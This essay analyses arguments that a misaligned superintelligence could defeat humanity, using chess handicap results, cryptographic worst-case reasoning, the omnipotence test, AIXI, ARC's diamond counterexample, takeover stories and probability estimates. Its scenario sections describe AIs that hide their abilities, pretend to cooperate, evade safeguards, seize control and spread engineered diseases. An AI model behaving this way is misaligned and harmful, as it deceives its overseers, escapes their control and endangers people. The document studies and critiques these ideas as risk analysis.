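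The argument leads to predictions, though not about particular moves, and this is the best reply to the charge that nothing could refute it. Someone who accepts the argument should expect more capable agents to achieve their goals more often in complex domains. They should also expect agents with open-ended goals to seek resources and avoid interference, and to come into conflict when they need the same resources. Researchers can test milder versions of these predictions now. If AI systems became much more capable and still never found loopholes that their designers had missed, that would count against the argument. The escape of agents from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 counts slightly in its favour.

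Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would defeat all of humanity. It might, but the lack of a safe test is a reason not to be almost certain that it would.

### How far the comparison with chess holds

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into its code. Developers can't do this with today's models, which acquire whatever aims they have in training. Yampolskiy notes that in most realistic cases people may know a system's goal only vaguely or not at all, and then they can predict much less about the outcome from its skill. In one variant of chess, the winner is the first player to lose all their pieces. Someone who knew that a player was brilliant, but not which version of chess was being played, could not predict whether that player would finish with many pieces or none.

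People also know all the rules of chess but only some of the rules of the real world. This makes an AI more likely to find an unexpected way to win, but also more likely to run into an unexpected obstacle, in addition to known ones such as chaos.

A future AI might not be as clearly superior to people as Deep Blue was at chess once it had beaten Kasparov. A reader of Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* complained that the theory switches between extremely powerful AI and AI that is better than people at some tasks but worse at others. The second kind has weaknesses that people can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 out of 15 games against a program that normally beats top professionals. He used a trick that another program had found.

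#### An extra queen

A better player can also lose by starting with too few resources. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that discussing the details is pointless because the amateur will lose. The physicist titotal, who had investigated diamondoid bacteria, tested this in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing against Stockfish, a program far better than any human, with some of Stockfish's pieces removed. As an ordinary amateur, titotal would have about a one-in-a-million chance of winning an equal game.

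With an extra queen, titotal easily beat Stockfish by avoiding big mistakes and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, titotal started with 39 points of pieces against 30, a lead of 30 per cent. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would make it 27 against 18, a lead of 50 per cent, and leave Stockfish with fewer pieces to attack with. An extra rook was much less useful, because it stays in the corner until late in the game.

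Stockfish is a fairly weak test, since nobody designed it to play with missing pieces. The volunteers behind another program, Leela Chess Zero, have trained versions to play this way. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports on slow games against club players and masters, and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) covers fast games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes a fast match against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players.

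| Program | Its handicap | Human opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | No queen | titotal | Human won about 9 games in 10 |
| Stockfish | No rook on one side | titotal | Human won about 1 game in 50 |
| Leela, slow games | No rook on one side | Club players and masters | Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |
| Leela, fast games | No rook on one side | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela won 7, drew 5 and lost 2 |
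| Leela, fast games | Queen given up for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Human won by 20 points to 14 |

Xiong was the only grandmaster to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge. These results show that the advantage a human needs depends heavily on how well the program exploits human mistakes. It also depends on how much time the human has to think. Playing without a rook, Leela performed almost 600 rating points better in fast games than in slow ones, although it moved quickly in both. A player rated that far above an opponent would normally score about 97 per cent of the points.

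A weaker player with a large enough advantage can still win. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess described beating Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Exchanging pieces simplified the game until the player could check every reply Leela might make. A weaker side may therefore do better by reducing a clever opponent's options than by trying to out-think it.

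Nobody knows what advantage would matter as much in a conflict with a superintelligence as an extra queen does in chess. Arbital suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might defeat the world's combined armed forces if it had a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start, but we can't tell from chess results whether that is realistic. titotal acknowledges that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side. But an AI that people caught early might face every army in the world while still depending on humans for electricity.

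One of titotal's readers replied that a superintelligence would not let people discover it while it was weak. Chess players know that a game has started, and their pieces can't change sides, but an AI could recruit helpers and gather resources before anyone realised there was a conflict. The size of humanity's advantage would therefore depend on how soon people noticed.

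## Why do researchers consider adversaries that could not physically exist?

If people can't predict what a more intelligent opponent will do, they can look for a design that would be safe whatever the opponent did. This is *worst-case analysis*, which means judging a design against the most capable adversary allowed, not the most likely one. Sometimes that adversary has powers that nothing could physically have. Cryptographers have reasoned this way since the 1940s, and some AI safety researchers have adopted the idea.

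### A cipher that unlimited computing cannot break

Suppose a general wants to send an officer a one-letter order, A for attack or R for retreat. They have secretly agreed on a random number from 0 to 25. The general moves the letter that many places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z, and an enemy intercepts the result, K.

K is 10 places after A, so if the number was 10, the order is to attack. But K is also 19 places after R, so if the number was 19, the order is to retreat. Each number had a 1 in 26 chance of being chosen, so K was equally likely under either order. If the enemy had put the chance of an attack at 70 per cent, the chance after seeing K is

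(0.7 × 1/26) / (0.7 × 1/26 + 0.3 × 1/26) = 0.7

The enemy has learned nothing, and a faster computer wouldn't help, because trying all 26 numbers produces all 26 letters and nothing shows which one the general wrote. A longer message needs a new random number for every letter. Cryptographers call this method the *one-time pad*. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon considered an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. He called a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting a message leaves the enemy's probabilities for its meaning unchanged, as it does here.

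A huge number of keys doesn't guarantee secrecy. If the general instead replaced each letter using a secret table, there would be about 4 × 10²⁶ possible tables. Yet Shannon calculated that a message of about 30 English letters would usually have only one sensible reading, which an enemy with unlimited computing could find by trying every table. Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Reyzin explains in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* that each key can also be safely used for only one message. If the general used the same number twice and the enemy intercepted K both times, the enemy would know that the order hadn't changed.

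Only this enemy's computing power is unlimited. The pad doesn't help if the officer takes a bribe, and it doesn't prevent tampering. An enemy who already knew that the order was to attack could move K another 17 places, to B, and the officer would read it as an order to retreat. Cryptographers can prove things about an impossibly powerful enemy because they specify exactly what it can and can't do.

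### Security that rests on a hard problem

Few people can exchange secret keys that are as long as everything they will ever send. Reyzin points out that any more efficient scheme has to assume a limit on the adversary's computing power, so most everyday encryption relies on some problem being too hard to solve. Stinson (1995) writes in *Cryptography* that, in practice, people call a system computationally secure if the best known attack would take too long, which doesn't prove that the system is secure. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 showed that beliefs about how hard a problem is can be wrong, and some such beliefs in cryptography also failed that year.

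In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day. No working systems were at risk.

The results Anthropic published on 30 November were less damaging. They concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two existing US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on certain lattice problems being hard even for a quantum computer. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for some problems of this kind. Its running time grows roughly like n^(log n), where n measures the size of one component of the lattice. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. For a rough comparison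 with exponential growth, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies 2ⁿ by a 78-digit number, but n^(log₂ n) by only about 131,000.

The standards keep n fixed at 256, however, and the attack is infeasible at that size. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the weakest versions of the standards. Previously known attacks need vastly less computation, and they are still far from feasible.

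The panel expects someone to improve the attack, but doesn't know whether improvements will ever threaten real systems. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, says Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), assessed the results and remains confident in both. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, even finds the results reassuring, because AI companies have been looking for weaknesses in the standards and this was the best they found. That is a fair point about 2026, but it will need checking again as the models improve.

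The lattice work is easy to confuse with a different discovery made public the same week. US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, though with no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the two discoveries are separate (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The agencies haven't named the affected systems.

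A faster algorithm can't weaken the one-time pad, because Shannon's proof doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. For anyone who can't use a pad, CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems so that people can replace a broken scheme quickly.

### The omnipotence test

Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* applies similar reasoning to AI. Designers imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then do harm, they should treat this as a bug, however unlikely such power may be.

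In cryptography, the adversary is someone other than the cipher's designers, but in AI safety it may be the system the designers are building. No barrier could contain an omnipotent agent that wanted to get out, so the designers can pass the test only by building a system that wouldn't want to do harm, or that would stop when its power grew.

Arbital defends the test with an example about a rocket. Suppose NASA discovered that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and make its engines explode. Even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, the engineers would conclude that the program handled some general case wrongly, and that the same mistake might show up in other ways.

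Something similar happened in 1996, after engineers reused software from the Ariane 4 rocket in the new Ariane 5. They had left one calculation unprotected against very large numbers because they had assumed, correctly, that the number could not get that large on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, the number grew too big, and the rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch. This supports the advice not to let safety depend on a guess about conditions, at least where the guess is easy to remove.

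An AI system's abilities are one such condition. Suppose programmers plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one. Their plan assumes that they can react to any gain in time. Under the omnipotence test, the system should instead detect the new ability itself and wait until somebody approves its use. Arbital also counts it as a bug if the system searches for a way around a security measure, even if the designers are sure it won't find one.

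#### Two lines of defence

Designers can use the test and still take physical limits into account. Arbital recommends two lines of defence. For the first, designers assume that every external barrier will fail, and try to make the system harmless whatever it learns or becomes able to do. For the second, they assume that this attempt has failed and the system is hostile, and they add barriers that could prevent a total catastrophe if the system has realistic abilities and obeys the known laws of physics.

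For example, designers might build a system that doesn't want to contact the outside world without permission. They might also put its computers inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, away from any mobile phone mast. The cage wouldn't stop an omnipotent system, but it is worth having because the system probably won't be omnipotent.

#### An imagined heating system

Suppose an agent controls the heating in an office building. It gets a higher score the closer the rooms stay to 21°C and the less fuel it uses. People open windows, which makes its job harder. If it controls only the radiators, it can score at most 90 out of 100, and it behaves well.

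If the AI could bring about anything, it would get rid of the people, because an empty building with sealed windows would score 99. It fails the test because its score leaves out something its designers care about.

The designers would do better to list what the agent may do and forbid everything else than to forbid particular actions. An omnipotent agent that is forbidden to lock the doors still has countless other ways to empty a building. But if it may only adjust the radiators, new powers make no difference, because none of them is on the list.

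New knowledge could still make a difference, because adjusting radiators is on the list and an agent that knew every fact would know that keeping one office at 14°C for a month would make the tenants leave. The designers would have to stop it from choosing settings for their effect on people's behaviour. They could do this by making it calculate each setting from the current temperature with a fixed formula. That version would pass, but it would do no more than a thermostat does.

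### Idealised agents and counterexamples

Two other research methods use impossible or improbable cases. One is to study agents with unlimited computing power. The best known is AIXI, which computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. It discards programs that contradict its observations, then picks the action with the highest expected reward, which is a weighted average over the remaining programs.

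No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. It is still useful to researchers because extra computing power wouldn't fix its flaws. For example, AIXI pursues its reward signal, so if it learned that it could take control of the signal, it would have a reason to do so. It also treats its own thinking as happening outside the world it observes, so it can't properly represent an accident that destroys its computer. But real systems take shortcuts and may go wrong in ways AIXI wouldn't, and today's language models in particular are very unlike AIXI.

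The other method comes from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021. One researcher proposes a way to train a safe AI, and another tries to describe a case in which the proposal would fail. The case has to be coherent but needn't be likely. If the researchers find one, they change or abandon the proposal, much as mathematicians give up a conjecture after a single counterexample.

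In the centre's standard example, an AI guards a diamond, and people want it to tell them whether the diamond is still there. One proposal is to reward the AI when its answer matches what people know to be true. The counterexample is an AI that has learned to give the answer a person watching the camera would believe. In every training case where people know the truth, this AI and an honest one give the same answer, so training can't distinguish them. Their answers would differ only when a thief had put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera.

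This kind of criticism takes little effort because nobody has to build anything, but it can lead researchers to reject proposals that would be good enough in combination. Three safeguards that each fail in one case in ten would all fail in only one case in a thousand, if their failures were unrelated. A good counterexample may show that the failures are related. If all three safeguards relied on people knowing what had happened to the diamond, the same photograph would make them all fail.

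### Does the standard ask too much?

The heating system example suggests that perhaps no useful system can pass the omnipotence test. An agent that negotiates contracts or runs a hospital has to think about how people will react, and if it knew every way to influence them, it would be dangerous unless its aims were almost exactly right. Most people would fail the test too. Few of us would trust even a kind neighbour with unlimited power, and constitutions divide power among several people partly for this reason. Limiting power works fairly well among humans, but no human is far more capable than all the others combined.

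Arbital allows a system to pass the test by noticing that something strange has happened and shutting itself down, so it doesn't have to use unlimited power well. This makes the test much easier to pass, provided that the change is easy to notice. A system that became 1 per cent more capable every day would be nearly 38 times as capable after a year, but no single day's change would look strange. To notice the change, the system would have to compare itself with the last version people had approved.

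A commenter named Paul thought it would be "pretty ambitious" to extend the test to parts of a system, so that the system stayed safe even if one part became omniscient and the others didn't. For example, one AI might write software while another checks it. Paul doubted that either could get far ahead of the other without anyone noticing, and thought people could say fairly precisely how big a gap was safe. The reply was that the system should detect a dangerous gap and stop. If people can say how big a gap is safe, they could set the system to stop when the gap exceeds that size, and the disagreement would matter much less in practice.

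Another problem is that a system's behaviour with infinite power may be undefined. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has no best option if it can make any number, since one more would always be better. For a trained model, there may be no fact about what it would do with omnipotence, because nothing in its training resembles it. Designers can avoid the paradoxes of infinite power by asking what the system would do with ten times its present abilities, then a thousand times. Harm that began at ten times would be much more urgent than harm that began only when the system could rewrite the laws of physics. But designers would then have to guess about the system's future abilities, which the test was meant to avoid.

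Preparing for extreme cases also takes time and money away from more likely ones. Most cryptographers accept less than perfect secrecy. They use schemes that might fail one day, keep alternatives ready and try to replace a scheme before anyone can break it. NIST has already chosen a backup standard, HQC, that isn't based on lattices. If AI designers followed this practice, they would mostly identify their assumptions and prepare for some to be wrong.

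Replacing a system after it fails is enough only if the failure did no irreversible harm. A bank can switch to a new cipher, but it can't take back messages that a spy copied years ago and can now read. Similarly, a superintelligence that had taken control might prevent people from installing a better one. This is the best reason to demand more of such a system than of most software. It applies only to systems that could do irreversible harm, so a heating controller, for example, doesn't need to pass the omnipotence test.

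### A design rule is not a forecast

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) separates several reasons for assuming the worst and argues that people often confuse them. Only some of these reasons imply that the worst case is likely.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Is the bad case likely? |
|---|---|
| An adversary is searching for weaknesses | Yes, if there is a weakness it can find |
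| A process with no hostile intent is choosing among mostly bad options | As likely as the bad options are common |
| Researchers want a method that works in every case | Not necessarily |
| Effort makes the most difference in cases that are worse than expected | No |
| Many separate things could go wrong | Each is unlikely, but the total risk may be large |

The first two are easy to confuse. Suppose one in a million of an AI's possible actions would get past its overseers and cause a disaster. An AI that chose at random would almost never pick such an action, but a hostile AI that could examine a billion actions would almost certainly find one. Training is different because it isn't a search for a dangerous model. If half the models that training might produce are safe, and all are equally likely, training has a 50 per cent chance of producing a safe one.

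The fourth reason depends on how likely success already is. Shlegeris imagines that humanity's chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as researchers make progress. On the standard version of this curve, a little extra progress raises the chance by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the present chance, so it helps about 25 times as much when p is 50 per cent as when it is 99 per cent. A researcher who thinks success is likely should therefore work on situations that are worse than expected, where extra progress helps more, and one who thinks failure is nearly certain should work on situations that are better than expected.

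To illustrate the last reason, suppose a project could fail in 100 independent ways, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The chance of at least one failure is nearly 10 per cent, so it may be worth preventing failures that each sound far-fetched.

Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits, reduces the issue to two questions: when people should expect things to go badly, and when they should concentrate on cases where things do. The omnipotence test addresses the second. It is like the rule that a lift's cables must hold several times its maximum load, which engineers follow without expecting anyone to load the lift that heavily.

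The rule that designers should assume every barrier will fail applies only to the first line of defence. Alarmed readers may treat it as a forecast, but a second line of defence would be pointless if every barrier always failed. Dismissive readers also mistake the test for a forecast when they conclude that the danger is refuted because omnipotence is impossible. The heating agent would put a good temperature above the people in the building whether or not it ever got the power to remove them.

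The chance that a system does great harm is roughly the chance that it would do so if it had enough power, multiplied by the chance that such a system gets that power. The omnipotence test is only about the first chance. For the heating agent, the first chance is 100 per cent and the second is close to zero, so it has a design flaw but isn't much of a danger. If designers could be sure that a superintelligence passed the test, they wouldn't need to estimate its chance of getting power. If it failed, the danger would depend on how much power it could get, and Yudkowsky's expectation that it would get enough to defeat humanity needs separate evidence.

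## What can a written scenario or a probability estimate show?

People who expect a misaligned superintelligence to defeat humanity have supported the claim with detailed stories and probability estimates. Writing a story requires filling in steps that a general argument can leave out, so readers can object to particular steps. Anyone who gives an estimate commits to a degree of belief that the whole sequence of events will happen.

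### Three stories

One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a story about an AI called Sable. It has long-term memory, gets better the more machines it runs on, and reasons mostly in strings of numbers that people can't read. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the main passages and compares them with a video retelling. Sable works on maths problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips, doing at least fourteen thousand years' worth of human thinking. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when the book came out, but holds back to avoid attention. It evades its developer's safeguards, influences its own next round of training and builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. A pandemic follows, and in the end everyone dies. Adler's review,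 which has the same title as the book, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know only the endpoint and not these steps, as someone can know that an ice cube will melt without knowing how each molecule will move.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its programming and then its research. By September 2027 the AI is secretly working against the company. Researchers find signs of this, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is two months behind. A superintelligent successor wins the government's trust, builds a robot economy and kills everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In another ending, the committee slows down and people keep control. The story assumes that AI can speed up AI research enormously and that rivalry outweighs caution. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their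 goal was "predictive accuracy", though they call the story one of many possible futures. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but thought it would probably come later.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) tells the story of U3, a model that improves itself in a training loop. Its developers worry about its aims and can't read its thoughts, but they continue because of competition. U3 pretends to cooperate while it secretly takes control of the company's computers, and it later attacks humanity with engineered diseases. Some people survive under its control, so the story ends in disempowerment rather than extinction. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, presents the story as a plausible nightmare but does not expect progress to be that fast.

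The three stories are not independent evidence, because in each one a company trains an AI that hides its aims, and disease causes many of the deaths. Wilke's doubts about designing a supervirus therefore apply to all of them. *AI 2027* does deal with one of RAND's requirements, since its AI builds robots to replace human workers before it attacks. But *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the story gives only one side advanced technology. If an AI can design new diseases by 2030, people should have much better ways to detect and treat them by then. This is a good objection to the ending, although in the story people get most of their technology from the AI that is deceiving them.

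### How the predictions in *AI 2027* turned out

The story contains dated predictions, so people can check its early part. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by the story's own team, found that by the start of 2026 measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent. Some of that rise may come from dropping several old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores that AI had failed to reach.

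An independent project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, follows 53 predictions. In spring 2026 it rated 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, 13 as just starting to come true, and 4 as behind. It was too early to test the other 9. In October, Todd (2026) compared many forecasts of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and counted *AI 2027* among the most accurate.

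| Prediction | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85 per cent on a standard programming test by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5 per cent | AI Futures Project |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals in late 2025 | The lead was 2 months at most | AI Futures Project |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year | Todd |
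| An AI becomes an exceptional hacker in early 2027 | This happened about a year early | *AI 2027 Tracker* |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | This had not happened by August | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |

This is a good record for such a specific forecast, and it makes the story harder to dismiss as science fiction. But almost all of that record concerns claim 1, that developers build a superintelligence. Nobody can yet grade the chapters in which an AI takes over a government and kills everyone. Those chapters depend heavily on what politicians and company directors decide, and the record on such matters is worse. The team's largest error was about how much attention the public would give AI, at least as measured by the survey the team had chosen, and it was also wrong about China.

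An earlier scenario, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026, shows the same pattern. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the scenario's technical forecasts held up but most of its forecasts about politics and culture did not. Readers who trust *AI 2027* because of its technical predictions therefore have much less reason to trust it about the committee's 6–4 vote.

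### Why detail is persuasive

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high. But the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone, because the break happens whenever both do. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

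A detailed takeover story can seem more likely than it is. If it has five steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance of happening given the ones before, the whole story has about a 3 per cent chance. Even if a story has ten details that are each 90 per cent likely given the ones before, it has only a 35 per cent chance of being right about all of them. So a reader who finishes *AI 2027* thinking that events will probably go this way is almost certainly mistaken, and its authors would agree.

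Removing an assumption makes a story more likely. AI in Context's video about Sable drops two of the book's assumptions. In the book, Sable's thoughts are unreadable and it is a single mind spread over thousands of chips. In the video, it reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, as current models do. These changes suggest that the plot doesn't depend on those two assumptions, though they don't show that the rest of it would work.

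Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares use parables and the Sable story where readers would expect evidence. The complaint is fair about the story, since an invented event can't support a claim about real ones. But a story can show that a set of assumptions fits together, and finding a contradiction in it would be useful. Detail also lets other people find mistakes. If Kokotajlo and colleagues had written only that AI would become powerful and that governments would react badly, critics could not have said they were wrong about China.

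### Why refuting one story isn't enough

Showing that Sable's plan would fail doesn't show that every other plan an AI might have would fail too. The claim that some route to catastrophe exists is much weaker than the claim that a particular route would work, so it is more likely to be true. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people make a broader version of the mistake of rejecting every route because one seems implausible. They find it implausible that an AI would go rogue, and then dismiss every way in which superintelligence could end in disaster. Nielsen is more worried about the power that superintelligence would give to whoever controls it, whether a person or the AI. Nielsen's example is a cult that gets an AI's help to design a virus.

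How much other routes add to the overall risk depends on how the routes are related. Suppose there are three, each with a 10 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If they all depend on the same uncertain fact, so that either all three lead to a catastrophe or none does, the chance is only 10 per cent.

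The truth is probably somewhere between these. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a misaligned superintelligence exists and acts against people. If it does, each of the three routes has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, independently of the others. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³), or 17.5 per cent. Closing one route lowers this to 15 per cent. Halving the chance that such an AI exists and acts against people would lower it to 8.75 per cent, and would also reduce the risk from routes nobody had thought of. For the same reason, an objection to a step that all the stories share matters more than an objection to the choice of weapon in one of them.

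Each refutation of a proposed route to catastrophe should still lower the estimated chance that a route exists. Someone might think there is a 50 per cent chance that no route exists and a 50 per cent chance that exactly one of ten candidates would work. Ruling out one candidate lowers the chance that a route exists to about 47 per cent, and ruling out eight lowers it to about 17 per cent. But if this person had assigned half of the chance that a route exists to routes nobody has described, ruling out the same eight would lower it only to about 38 per cent. People who say that a superintelligence would find a way are assigning nearly all of that chance to undescribed routes.

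### Mapping the causes

A more careful approach is to set out the causes of a catastrophe as a chain and examine each link. An analyst using Sienicki and Sienicki's pathway-and-barrier method, from October 2026, treats each link as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and asks what would carry the process forward at that point and what could stop it.

Sienicki and Sienicki also give a formula for the total chance of a permanent outcome. In simplified notation, it is

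p(1 − Q) + g

Here p is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance that, if one happens, humanity still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. g is the chance of one of those three outcomes without such a catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment. If p is 10 per cent, Q is 95 per cent and g is 2 per cent, the total is 2.5 per cent. Better shelters and food stores might raise Q to 99 per cent, which would reduce the risk from catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent but leave g at 2 per cent.

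These numbers are only an illustration. Sienicki and Sienicki give none, because they don't think anyone has the evidence to fill in the formula. They also warn against multiplying the same factors for every route. How independently an AI can act matters much more if it is pursuing its own plan than if a person is using it as a weapon.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws flowcharts for six kinds of risk, each leading from a hazard through an event to its consequences. In the chart for biological attacks, somebody releases a design tool, and a malicious person uses it to design, make and spread a disease. Governments and companies could intervene at several points, for example by limiting what the tool can do or containing an outbreak.

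The chart for a sudden loss of control is much less detailed. In it, a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and drones, and humanity dies out. Nearly all the safeguards come at the beginning, such as halting development before an AI becomes too capable. Chin observes that people who argue for the likelihood of this kind of takeover usually don't describe how it would physically happen, and instead present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence. Chin had to take the chart's steps from a work of fiction.

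Drawing a story as a flowchart shows where evidence is missing, though it doesn't add any. RAND assumed a hostile AI and studied only whether it could succeed, which supplied some of the missing evidence for the physical steps. The later steps in Chin's chart lack safeguards, which may also be a product of the story, since a writer whose AI always wins has little reason to describe what might have stopped it.

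### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to estimate the probability of a chain like this is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. He divided the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
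| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% |
| This destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. Both figures are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has since advanced so much that the first two premises look far more likely. If those two premises were certain and the other four probabilities stayed the same, the result would be about 10 per cent.

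Yudkowsky has argued that chains like this make the final estimate too low, an error he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. Giving Trump a 50 per cent chance at each produced an overall chance of about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself show that the estimate was too low, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. But a candidate who had already cleared five hurdles would probably be strong enough to clear the sixth, so the later probabilities should have been well above 50 per cent.

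Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, but people find this hard to do properly. They also hesitate to call anything almost certain, and these small underestimates compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If six premises are each 90 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true is 53 per cent. Someone who cautiously rates each at 80 per cent gets 26 per cent, about half as much. The result also leaves out any catastrophe that could happen without all the premises being true.

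The bias can go the other way. Someone could list five things that must go right for humanity to survive, such as companies cooperating and safety tests working, and give each an 80 per cent chance. That makes survival 33 per cent likely. Someone else could list five things that must go wrong, give each an 80 per cent chance, and conclude that survival is 67 per cent likely. Trying both lists is an easy way to find out whether an estimate comes from a person's beliefs or from how they divided up the question.

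### Surveys and forecasts

Surveying many people avoids relying on one person's chain of reasoning. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) describes a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median chance given for "extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction" was 5 per cent. Among researchers who had thought about the question a lot, the median was 9 per cent. Thinking about the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may think about them more. Shariatmadari reports that Yudkowsky, who has thought about the question for most of his adult life, puts his own estimate above 99 per cent.

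Answers to such questions are also inconsistent. In a 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked one group of researchers for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent. It asked another group for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The median answer was 10 per cent, even though an outcome can't be more likely to happen in one particular way than to happen at all. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or to the same mistake that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made.

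Experience in building AI doesn't guarantee good forecasts of what it will do. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 researchers gave 2054 as the median date for AI to solve an unsolved maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

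Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, have given much lower estimates of the danger. In a 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, against 3 per cent for the AI experts. However, Todd finds that superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did. That is a reason to give their low figure less weight, because anyone who expected weak AI would also expect little danger from it. But we don't know what they would have answered if they had foreseen the progress. They may also have doubted that even a very capable AI could kill everyone, and nothing that has happened since 2022 shows that doubt to be wrong.

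*Book Review*, an essay about Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that it is hard to get the chance of the full disaster within ten years below 5 to 10 per cent. Yet someone could give each of the five claims in the argument a 40 per cent chance, which is hardly dismissive, and get 1 per cent overall. Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent requires about 63 per cent for each claim. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much, so the arithmetic alone can't show that an estimate of 1 per cent is foolish.

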